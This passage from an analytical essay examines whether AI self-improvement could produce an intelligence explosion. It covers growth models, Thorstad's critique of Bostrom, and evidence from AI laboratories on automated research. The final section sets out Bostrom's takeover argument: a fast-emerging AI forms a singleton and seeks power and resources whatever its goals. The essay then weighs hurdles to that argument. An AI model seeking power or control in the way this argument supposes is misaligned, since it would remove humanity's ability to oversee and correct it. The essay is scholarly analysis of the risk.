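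Bostrom's calculation starts at what he calls the crossover, the point after which most of a system's improvement comes from its own work. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide written for an online reading group on the book, shows how far an ordinary company is from that point. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use, and its employees spend half a percent of their working hours searching. This saves them 0.05 percent of their time, so it barely speeds up the next improvement. Bostrom's explosion takes considerably longer if the calculation starts before the crossover. If the system at first contributes a tenth as much as the outside researchers, the same equation takes just over five years to reach infinity.

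The assumption about recalcitrance matters even more. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, points out that growth is only exponential if recalcitrance is constant, and roughly linear if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. The table keeps Bostrom's starting point and varies only how recalcitrance changes each time intelligence doubles.

| When intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | First doubling | Thousandfold rise | Infinite? |
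|---|---|---|---|
| Halves (Bostrom's example) | 7.5 months | 18 months | After 18 months |
| Falls by 29 percent | 9 months | 3.3 years | After 3.4 years |
| Stays the same | 10.5 months | 13 years | Never |
| Rises by 41 percent | 13 months | 130 years | Never |
| Doubles | 15 months | 2,150 years | Never |

The first doubling takes about twice as long in the bottom row as in the top one, but the thousandfold rise takes more than a thousand times as long. Measurements of AI capability are noisy, so someone who had seen only the first doubling would struggle to tell which row described AI's growth.

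### Does recalcitrance fall?

Bostrom supports the top row by referring to Moore's law. He supposes that a system doubles in capacity every 18 months, roughly in line with past progress in hardware and software, while people put constant effort into improving it. Going from 2 to 4 then takes as much effort as going from 1 to 2 but adds twice as much capacity, so the effort per unit halves with each doubling.

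Thorstad replies that this misreads history in two ways. First, the doubling was in hardware capacity, and he has already argued that intelligence rises much more slowly than hardware capacity. Second, the research effort grew. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising for hardware, and rising strongly for intelligence. If so, Bostrom's formula would not give even exponential growth.

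Bostrom is a little more careful than this suggests. He cites history only for the pace of improvement, and adds the condition "if achieved by means of roughly constant optimization power". But with that condition, the calculation only illustrates what would happen if recalcitrance fell, so Thorstad is right that Bostrom lacks evidence that it does fall.

Thorstad's point about rising effort weakens Bostrom's argument much less than Thorstad thinks, because he measures effort per doubling, while recalcitrance is effort per unit of improvement. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971, but it added about three million times as many transistors. The effort per extra transistor had therefore fallen by a factor of about 165,000. Bostrom assumed a slightly faster fall. With the slower fall and the same starting speed, his equation makes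 intelligence infinite after about 23 months instead of 18.

So the reply depends on Thorstad's other point, that transistors are not intelligence. As in the last section, the result varies with how we convert one to the other. If intelligence rises with the square root of the transistor count, the chip figures still imply that recalcitrance fell about a hundredfold, and growth would still be faster than exponential in Bostrom's model. If each doubling of transistors adds one point of intelligence, recalcitrance rose eighteenfold, as Thorstad says. Nobody has shown which conversion is right, if either is, so we can't tell from Moore's law whether recalcitrance is rising or falling.

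### Bostrom's other reasons

Bostrom also gives five more specific reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Thorstad accepts three of them as plausible descriptions of the future, but thinks Bostrom reads too much into them:

- **Brain emulation.** If the first human-level AI is a computer simulation of a brain, engineers could soon make it faster by simplifying it, or simulate other people's brains as well. Thorstad agrees that the first improvements might come quickly, but Bostrom himself expects diminishing returns to follow.
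- **Content.** An AI could learn a great deal by reading something like the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad answers that humanity as a whole already has this knowledge, and it has only taken us so far.
- **Hardware.** Developers could run the AI on more or faster machines. Thorstad answers that decades of rapid hardware growth have not produced an explosion.

Bostrom's remaining two arguments are that a single insight might complete a superintelligence, and that general reasoning might at some point become the main source of progress and let a system improve itself rapidly. Thorstad thinks these restate the hope behind the singularity hypothesis, because Bostrom offers no evidence that either scenario will happen.

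This is mostly fair. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, one commenter asked why anyone would build a human-level AI that could read very fast without having it read most of the internet first. Developers did train language models on much of the internet years before those models could do any serious AI research, so most of the easy gains from reading came before the crossover. Another commenter noted that unused hardware and unread text provide only one-off gains. Such gains could contribute to a burst of progress, and so to the weak version, but they cannot keep recalcitrance low for ten doublings.

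The guide also lays out Bostrom's argument in numbered steps and marks its unstated assumptions. One is that recalcitrance won't grow much between the crossover and superintelligence. The strong version is about this interval, and the reasons on Thorstad's list mostly concern its beginning.

Bostrom separately argues that optimization power will rise because AI near the human level will attract attention and money. The guide tested a similar idea on renewable energy. Rich countries' funding for it rose steeply around 1980, yet several measures of its progress followed almost straight lines. This was a quick look at one group of technologies, but it suggests that more effort does not always bring visibly faster progress.

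Benthall goes further than Thorstad and argues that recalcitrance must become very high. Much of intelligence is prediction, and a machine can improve its predictions in only four ways. It can calculate more accurately, calculate faster, start from better assumptions or find better data. Its calculations cannot be more than perfectly accurate, and its hardware limits their speed. In Benthall's view, it cannot intelligently choose better starting assumptions, because these are by definition whatever it believes before it sees any data. To get better data, it has to interact with the outside world, and the resources this takes depend on what the world is like.

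Benthall concludes that self-improvement through algorithms alone is too limited to cause an intelligence explosion. But the ceilings on accuracy and speed might be far above today's systems, and Benthall doesn't estimate how far. Benthall's point about starting assumptions applies only to a machine working on itself in isolation. A machine that builds a successor can try many learning algorithms, each with different built-in assumptions, and keep the one that predicts best.

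Thorstad has defeated one argument for faster-than-exponential growth, but such growth is still possible. Bostrom's example is an extreme case in which every doubling takes the same effort as the last, so ideas never get harder to find. Recalcitrance falls as long as each doubling takes less than *twice* the effort of the last. If researchers don't duplicate each other's work, this is the same as the earlier condition that r exceeds 1. The estimates of r for AI software don't depend on Bostrom's reading of Moore's law, so Thorstad's criticism of that reading doesn't affect them, though they remain uncertain.

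### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Most recent models of self-improvement say that capability, A, grows at a rate proportional to some power of A:

dA/dt = k · A^p

If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is even slightly above 1, A becomes infinite at a finite date. These equations allow no growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite, which is awkward for anyone who finds infinity absurd. Sandberg reports that economists have usually chosen equations that exclude such explosive growth, and that one pair argued that only the exponential case is plausible because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible.

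Ord has a different answer. The gap between exponential growth and infinity comes from using powers of A, and other equations fill it. His main example is:

dA/dt = A · log A

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is log A. This rises without limit as A rises, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. The rate of change of log A is also log A, so log A grows exponentially. A therefore grows double-exponentially, meaning that the number of times it has doubled grows at a steady percentage rate.

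Suppose A starts at 2, doubles once in the first year, and each year doubles twice as many times as it did the year before. A is 4 after one year, 16 after two, 256 after three, 65,536 after four and over four billion after five, but it never becomes infinite.

The reason is how quickly the doubling times shrink. Going from 2 to 4 takes a year, from 4 to 8 takes seven months, and from 8 to 16 takes five. These times approach zero, but so slowly that their sum grows without limit. In a hyperbola that also takes a year to go from 2 to 4, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so all the doublings from 2 onward take two years in total.

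Ord turns this into a general test. If capability grows at some rate f(A), the time it takes to climb from its starting level to infinity is:

time to infinity = ∫ dA / f(A)

where the integral runs from the starting level upwards without end. If the answer is a finite number, growth reaches infinity on that date, provided that f(A) stays positive all the way. For A² the answer is finite, and for A · log A it isn't.

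Growth could follow this equation if A is the number of AI researchers and each of them contributes a little more when there are more colleagues to learn from, in proportion to log A. Multiplying the number of researchers by the contribution of each gives A · log A. After finishing his 1985 article, Solomonoff similarly guessed that a machine with n times the processing capacity would be much more than n times as productive at science, because its parts could share everything they know, while human scientists have to talk to each other. Most growth models instead assume that extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. Even a little duplication, or new ideas becoming slightly harder to find, would push growth below Ord's curve.

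A rising growth rate is therefore weaker evidence of approaching infinity than it looks. Suppose some measure of intelligence grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the one after, and so on. It would never reach infinity, although many people would call its growth hyperbolic. It would still pass a thousand times its starting level in the fourteenth month.

### Generation time

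Ord thinks growth of this kind would be of only minor interest if self-improvement were perfectly continuous. But each round of a real feedback loop takes time. If a microphone is 30 metres from a loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the feedback gets louder in steps of that length. In AI research, the length of each step is called the generation time. It can be months or years, because people or machines have to design, train or manufacture something before the next round can benefit from it.

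In a loop with steps, capability becomes infinite at a finite date only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.
2. Capability eventually passes every finite level as the generations continue.

Ord proves that these conditions are necessary and jointly sufficient. If the first fails, only finitely many generations fit before any given date, and each adds only a finite amount. If the second fails, capability stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many generations.

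Exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other. If every generation takes six months and squares the capability of the one before, starting from 2, capability is a 309-digit number after five years, but it never becomes infinite. If each generation instead adds only one point, but the first takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the last, capability becomes infinite after a year.

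This is why Ord looks at generation time rather than doubling time. In the squaring example, the doubling time shrinks towards zero while the generation time stays at six months. So we can't tell from AI's falling doubling time alone whether its capability would reach infinity in a finite time.

Solomonoff's ever-quicker doublings of computer speed, in the simplified form described earlier, meet both conditions. The first takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last, so the total approaches four years:

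2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

After ten doublings, computers are 1,024 times as fast, and the four-year limit is only a day and a half away.

Infinitely many generations can fit into a finite time even if speed doesn't double with each one. Ord recounts that the robotics researcher Hans Moravec found it is enough for the nth generation to be n² times as fast as the first. The generations then take 2 years, 6 months, under 3 months and so on, which adds up to about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, they take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on, and the total grows without limit.

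Solomonoff's own equations also include how much money people spend on artificial researchers. The highest spending he considered would buy, in one year at the starting prices, as much research capacity as all human computer scientists have. At that level, the equations reach infinity after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending they take 11 years, and with a hundredth they take 21.5. A hundredth of the spending therefore takes less than five times as long, because the computing it buys keeps getting cheaper. But the equations assume that every improvement takes effect immediately, when in reality faster computers take time to manufacture.

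### What a minimum generation time does

In the simplified version of Solomonoff's example, the tenth doubling of computer speed takes a day and a half and the twentieth takes two minutes. Those two minutes would have to include designing the new computers, making them and moving the researchers onto them. Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. If there is a shortest possible generation time, however short, only finitely many generations fit into any finite period, so computer speed can't become infinite in that period.

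The table shows that this may make little difference. Each generation still doubles computing speed, and generations take 24 months, 12 months, 6 months and so on until they reach the minimum.

| Shortest possible generation | Thousandfold rise | Millionfold rise | Growth per year after reaching the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | just under 4 years | just under 4 years | infinite at 4 years |
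| One month | 4.3 years | 5.1 years | 4,096-fold |
| Three months | 5.3 years | 7.8 years | 16-fold |
| Six months | 7 years | 12 years | 4-fold |
| One year | 11 years | 21 years | 2-fold |

If each doubling takes at least one month, the thousandfold rise comes less than four months later than it would with no minimum. If each takes at least one year, the rise takes seven years longer than with no minimum, but still much less than the twenty years it would take if every doubling took two years. With a minimum of one second, the first 26 doublings would happen exactly on schedule, making computers 67 million times as fast.

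Once generations reach their minimum length, growth in these examples is exponential, because every generation brings the same percentage gain. If the percentage gain keeps rising, growth can stay faster than exponential even when generations stop getting shorter. Bostrom's equation gives an extreme example of this if the system improves in three-month steps, with the equation setting each step's gain from the system's intelligence at the start of that step.

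| Month | Bostrom's equation | The same equation in three-month steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| 18 | infinite | 6 |
| 24 | – | 26 |
| 30 | – | 1,400 |
| 33 | – | 233,000 |

On the date when intelligence was supposed to become infinite, the right-hand column puts it at six times its starting level. A year later it is more than a thousand times that level, and over the next three months it grows by a factor of more than 160. Intelligence stays finite throughout, but the growth is still worrying. The sensible objection is that no single generation of AI is likely to be 160 times as intelligent as the last. This objection concerns the size of the gains, so it applies whether or not intelligence becomes infinite.

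Some loops are much faster than three months. But the fastest, such as an agent redesigning its own harness, would probably run out of improvements soon, and the longer loops would then limit the rate of progress. A defender can reply that a laboratory runs many projects at once and can use the results of one before the others finish. This would make progress smoother and probably faster, but it wouldn't reduce the delays to zero.

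### The strong version without infinity

The strong version requires machines to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, not infinitely intelligent. A thousandfold rise takes only about ten doublings. So refuting the infinity in Bostrom's or Solomonoff's equations doesn't refute the strong version.

Some of the mockery directed at the idea of a singularity is therefore misplaced. But defenders get little support from models that reach infinity either. Such a model must fail before the date it gives for infinity, and a hyperbola does most of its rising just before that date. In Bostrom's example, intelligence is only about 51 times its starting level half a month before it becomes infinite. If some delay that he left out started to matter two weeks before the end, the model would have been right about a fiftyfold rise but unreliable about a thousandfold one.

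Ord sketches a sequence that seems more believable than either growth to infinity or steady progress. At first, AI capability grows exponentially at a pace set by human research. As AI takes over the work, AI generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs. When generations can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, and it eventually levels off as possible improvements run out. Growth is faster than exponential only during the transition between the two exponentials.

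The strictest reading of the strong version requires the percentage growth rate to keep rising until machines are far beyond us, and this sequence might not meet that requirement. In the example with a one-month minimum, the growth rate stops rising once computers are 32 times as fast, after five of the ten doublings in a thousandfold rise. That would be an odd reason to call the strong version false, because Thorstad describes his target as including prolonged exponential growth, and computers in the example become a thousand times as fast five months after the growth rate stops rising.

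The strong version could be false if the minimum generation time is long, or if gains shrink before the tenth doubling. Ord points out that measurements over a limited period can't establish whether growth would ever reach infinity, because much better returns at one level of capability can make up for poor returns at another. This is less of a problem for the strong version, which concerns only a finite increase in capability. But researchers would need evidence about returns over most of that increase, and so far they can study only the beginning of it.

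Generation times are easier to study, because companies already know how long it takes them to train a model and put it to work on the next one. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading laboratories to report these times, especially for initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows. If generation times fell from a year to three months and kept falling, the growth rate could keep rising even if the improvement from one model to the next did not get bigger.

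## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies now use their own models for much of the work of building the next ones. *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues' account of an expert workshop, describes two opposing interpretations of this. Some people think fully automated AI research is on its way, while others see a mundane extension of existing software. Both groups can cite the share of code that AI writes, because it measures the work that goes into research rather than the resulting progress.

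### What would count as evidence

AI speeds up AI research if a laboratory makes more progress with AI than it would have made with the same chips and human staff but no AI. Suppose a laboratory's models improve twice as fast as they did last year, but the laboratory also has three times as much computing power for experiments and a third more researchers. If the two inputs count equally and σ is 1, as in one row of the earlier table on chips and labour, its research effort has doubled without any help from AI. So whenever progress speeds up, the growing supply of chips could also be the explanation.

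Steady progress doesn't show that AI contributes nothing to AI research. Chip makers kept Moore's law steady by hiring more researchers, and an AI company might likewise keep its own progress steady by adding AI labour.

A July note by METR (2026) separates evidence about inputs to AI research from evidence about its output. Examples of AI helping with research are hard to weigh against human effort, and people mostly report the successes. To find AI's share of the output, researchers also have to estimate what human work and computing power contributed. They can only do this late, because they can't observe a capability until a model has it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that most existing data come from benchmarks, which may not reflect how much real research AI has taken over, and proposes other measurements for companies to track.

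One large jump in the pace of progress would be enough to support the weak version. The strong version would need evidence of a series of jumps, with each generation of AI raising the pace further in a way that extra chips couldn't explain. Even three or four such jumps would be only the start of a thousandfold rise.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

The plainest answer so far comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), which found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI is automating some parts of the work but humans remain involved. Decrypt (2026), in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and investment.

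By September, AI was making 91.3 percent of changes to DeepMind's production code, according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business and technology site. But only 11.9 percent of merge requests, which are proposals to add changes to the shared code, counted as fully autonomous. In the rest, Huxiu says, humans still had to set the direction, correct the AI several times or rewrite important parts themselves.

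The 88 percent figure may overstate the human share of the work. A change counts as fully autonomous only if a human gave fewer than three rounds of instructions. If an engineer used to spend ten hours on a change and now spends one hour sending the AI four messages, human work has fallen by 90 percent, but the change still counts toward the 88 percent. To know how much human work limits the pace, we would need to measure the hours people spend, not the number of changes they are involved in.

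In November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He used the term in its broad sense.

The two statements can both be true. AI could be doing much of the work that keeps DeepMind on its old trend, which would make it a major factor without causing any acceleration. Kavukcuoglu also spoke several weeks after the report, when the company had released more models. But an executive's judgement is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and frequent releases don't necessarily mean fast progress, since a company can release the same improvements in smaller steps.

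The burst that the weak version predicts had not begun at DeepMind, according to the October measurement. The company's safety framework also sets one threshold for AI that automates machine learning research and another for AI that accelerates it, and Argon reached neither. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimates about a 31 percent chance that DeepMind will report crossing one of its alert thresholds for such research before the end of 2027. None of this is much evidence against the strong version, which is mainly about what happens once AI no longer has to wait for people.

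### From eight times the code to less than twice the progress

Anthropic has published larger numbers. Its article *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The next table lists other figures from that article, along with a calculation by METR (2026) and an estimate from Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for its model Claude Mythos Preview.

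| What AI is supposed to have increased | By how much |
|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, since 2024 | 8 times |
| Researchers' output, by their own estimate | About 4 times |
| Researchers' productivity, as METR infers it from the code | 2.3 to 2.7 times |
| Anthropic's research and development as a whole | "well short of" 2 times |

Estimates are smaller when they measure something closer to actual progress. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it doesn't account for quality. METR's range already allows for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, but METR lists reasons why the range may still be too high. AI may use twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing. Some of the new code takes so little effort that people write it even though it is worth only 5 to 20 percent as much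 as normal code. And some researchers may enjoy making things with AI that contribute nothing to their research.

The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. They estimated how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on the projects they would have been doing anyway, and the median estimate was four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, on a straightforward reading, the company would do equally well without its AI if every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour. The article's full title adds that its author would "radically shorten" their timelines if that were true, so they evidently had not taken the figure at face value.

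People are also poor judges of their own speed-up. Sixteen employees polled for the system card of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimated gains ranging from 30 to 700 percent.

METR points out that the bottom row is consistent with researchers becoming more than twice as productive. One reason is that an AI company's research depends on chips as well as labour, which is an example of Thorstad's bottleneck. If the two count equally and σ is 1, making researchers 2.5 times as productive raises total research effort only about 1.6 times.

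The bottom row matters most for the weak version. At 1.5 times the old pace, five years of progress would take three years and four months instead of one year. So in the spring of 2026 AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's research, but by much less than a burst requires. Anthropic has since released more capable models. A series of estimates for successive models, made in the same way, would be far more informative than any single estimate.

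### What OpenAI counts

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the August figure to 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour human workday. This includes the time of agents working in parallel and the helpers they start. All running time counts, whether or not the agent succeeds, so the figure doesn't mean that AI did three days' worth of a person's research.

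The number of experiments per researcher also rose, and in August it reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly, so it can't credit the whole increase to AI.

Other details suggest that AI is reducing delays in fixing failed experiments. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong, and OpenAI's staff say that agents are very good at fixing such problems. Attendance has declined this year, and one team has stopped holding the sessions so that it can work on other improvements. But people had to intervene at least once in over half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning is still a tiny fraction of what the agents do.

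OpenAI says overall progress probably won't keep pace with these figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more and more of its researchers' time. The figures give the weak version some support, since they show AI labour growing quickly in AI research, but they don't show how much faster OpenAI's models are improving as a result.

### Programmers outside the AI laboratories

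Two studies of other programmers show that much of the gain from writing code faster can be lost before the work becomes useful. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

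So the extra changes were apparently no worse than the old ones by that test. But the firm had made more output a target, which developers can meet partly by splitting their work into smaller changes. The title also points to the work of reviewing changes, which a count of them leaves out. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in its own work if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it.

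*AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that compared coding activity with finished products. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match.

Doing the same work faster is also different from doing more valuable work, so METR (2026) asked about value when it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of their data in minutes, when it would once have taken a long time. That is an enormous gain in speed, but the display may have been worth very little if the researcher would never have built it by hand.

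AI companies are unusual in having projects where better code quickly becomes a better product, so these results don't apply to them directly. The results are still a reason to expect much less progress than claims about code suggest. If AI research turned a 2.8-fold rise in coding into a 1.3-fold rise in progress, the effect would be real but far too small to be a burst. Neither study concerns AI that builds better AI, so they aren't evidence for or against the strong version.

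### Research with a score

Productivity figures mostly measure people working with AI help. Other tests measure how well AI does research itself, and it does best when someone else has defined success.

Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast, but would presumably get further with several weeks.

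Agents did much worse on a harder version of this kind of task. NanoGPT is a small language model that people compete to train as quickly as possible, and many of them have already improved on each other's methods. METR (2026) found that four of the records set between late 2025 and early 2026 were credited to an AI agent together with a human. Teams had built all four agents specially for such work, and METR judged AI's contributions "relatively shallow". The difference is a small example of fishing-out, since record-holding code has few easy improvements left, while code that a person can make four times as fast in an afternoon still has plenty.

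Agents have also done well in alignment research, which tries to make AI behave as people intend. In one Anthropic experiment, agents looked for ways a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 percent meant the strong model performed only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100 percent meant it performed as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in about a week. The agents reached 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

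The agents designed every experiment, but humans chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. The agents also worked about ten times as many hours as two people do in a week. At roughly $22 an hour, though, a company could easily afford that many hours every time.

In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) published a broader comparison, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. AI agents at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is good evidence that AI can do original research when it can test each idea and see the score.

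### Research without a score

Research also requires deciding which problems are worth working on. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans and 50 percent for guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), two other newer models scored close to chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

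That doesn't show that newer models have worse judgement. With only 92 pairs, someone tossing a coin would get 55 or more right about one time in 25, so the best of several models could reach 60 percent partly by luck. It is safer to conclude that nobody has shown that models have any clear ability at this task, and that models which improved greatly at other things between August and November did not visibly improve at it.

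Anthropic reports a more encouraging result from 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which was shown how the session turned out, then judged whether the AI's suggestion was better than the human's. It rated the AI's suggestion better 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64 percent for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

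This doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human had gone wrong. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative, but it concerns the next step in a session, and people usually find out within hours whether such a step was good. It may take years to find out whether a research proposal was worth pursuing, so a company has far fewer examples for AI to learn from.

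Anthropic replies that judgement of this kind may matter less than people think. New ideas like the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and in between researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks and fix it. If choosing directions is 5 percent of the work and AI does the rest almost instantly, then by Thorstad's arithmetic for bottlenecks, progress could become up to 20 times faster. That would be more than enough for the weak version, provided that chips didn't limit progress first.

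A permanent gap in judgement is a bigger problem for the strong version, because the ceiling of 20 would eventually stop the pace from rising. People also supplied the goal and the way to measure it in all of these successes. To support the strong version, AI would also have to improve the method of improvement, as Liu and colleagues' stricter definition requires.

### Has the singularity begun?

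Several company leaders say AI is already speeding up AI research. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying "We are now, like, in the singularity". Elon Musk had been saying the same since January. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said we were only in the "foothills", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers the phrase "the AI exponential".

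Axios defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. By that definition Altman might be right, since even a modest speed-up would qualify. But Axios also reports in the same article that humans still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computers, and that no company has achieved full recursive self-improvement.

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that none of these leaders has defined "singularity". He finds the suggestion that today's AI matches Good's ultraintelligent machine laughable. Eighteen months earlier, he had listed ten tasks to test whether AI was as good as the best humans, and by his count it could now do at most two. He adds that people can still switch the machines off, and that employers who cut staff because of AI are quietly hiring again.

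Marcus is right that we haven't reached Good's intelligence explosion, and his complaint about definitions is fair. But his count is from the summer, before the autumn's series of AI proofs in mathematics. His point about hiring concerns the wider economy, which could lag years behind the laboratories. His reply refutes the claim that the strong version has already come true, but it does almost nothing to refute the weak version. Marcus himself doesn't rule out superintelligence, though he thinks it most likely won't arrive this decade.

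A joint statement signed by the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, among others, is more careful. As reprinted by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, it says that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", and that it is hard to predict how much this will accelerate progress. This is a forecast by people who see unreleased models but also need investors.

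### What researchers and forecasters expect

Older surveys of experts are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The respondents' combined forecast gave machines a 50 percent chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, 13 years sooner than a similar survey had forecast the year before. Forecasts that change this much in a year are weak evidence, and both surveys came before coding agents did any serious research.

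Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits.

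Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first helps with programming and then gradually takes over whole research projects. They disagreed about what would happen after that. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at the leading companies.

The interviewers had told participants that an intelligence explosion meant AI building better AI "faster and better than the last time", until the process no longer needed humans. This definition is closer to the strong version than to the weak one, so someone could share the academics' doubts and still expect a burst of rapid progress.

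These 25 people were not a representative sample. The interviewers invited 182 people, whom they found through papers on self-improvement, related workshops and their own contacts. People who think the subject is silly are less likely to write about it or to accept an invitation. The split between companies and universities is also hard to interpret, because company researchers have seen more of what the newest models can do, but they also chose to work at those companies and many will get rich if the optimistic forecasts come true.

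Some outsiders have since moved towards the companies' view. In November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. One of his main reasons is AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

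How far that reason applies to AI research depends on how much the research resembles mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof, so AI gets a reliable score for its attempts. It also gets one when it tries to make training code faster, and it has improved just as dramatically at that. The TASTE results show no comparable advance in choosing between research proposals, where there is no such score. Patel's forecast is most convincing if Anthropic is right that most progress comes from work with a clear score.

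Ege Erdil, whose growth models appeared in earlier sections, gave a longer timeline two weeks later in a debate that Patel published. He estimated about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

Erdil's forecast is much more cautious than Patel's, but a 20 percent chance within little more than two years is still high for an event this large. Both forecasts bear on the weak version, because AI that matches or beats the best researchers could do the work that a burst requires. Neither forecast covers how much AI would improve after passing the best human experts, and the strong version requires it to improve by orders of magnitude.

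## What would each version mean for the risk from AI?

The best-known argument that AI could destroy humanity's future depends on the strong version. Bostrom made it in *Superintelligence*, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had made it in 2013. Yudkowsky was once so hopeful about the singularity that he founded an institute to bring it about sooner. As Thorstad presents it, the argument goes roughly like this:

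1. AI's intelligence grows at an accelerating rate, so superintelligence emerges quickly, within anything from minutes to a few years.
2. Because it emerges so quickly, one project gets far ahead of every rival.
3. That project's AI has "cognitive superpowers" that nobody can match. It can therefore form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.
4. Its goals could be almost anything, because a system can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis).
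5. Whatever its goals are, it will probably seek power and resources, because these help with most goals (the instrumental convergence thesis).
6. So unless people take strong precautions, humanity may soon suffer an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of most of its potential.

Steps 1 to 3 rely on the strong version. Fast growth gives one project its lead, and growth by orders of magnitude makes its AI too powerful to resist. Steps 4 and 5 are about motives and could be true even of a system that took a century to build.

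### Three hurdles

Thorstad concludes that doubting the strong version is a promising and neglected way to resist this argument. Even if a superintelligent AI would want to cause a catastrophe, someone still has to show that it could. He accepts that people can argue for existential risk without an intelligence explosion, and he commends those who have tried. But he thinks they have to show three things that the strong version would have made easier to establish:

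- **One system could take control.** If AI improves more slowly, rivals have time to compete for power, and people have time to learn and react.
- **Its abilities would be great enough.** The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument relies on more ordinary abilities, such as hacking, making money, influencing people and gaining access to weapons. These could do terrible harm without ending humanity's prospects. Thorstad notes growing agreement that even someone who used every existing nuclear weapon to try to kill everyone would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe.
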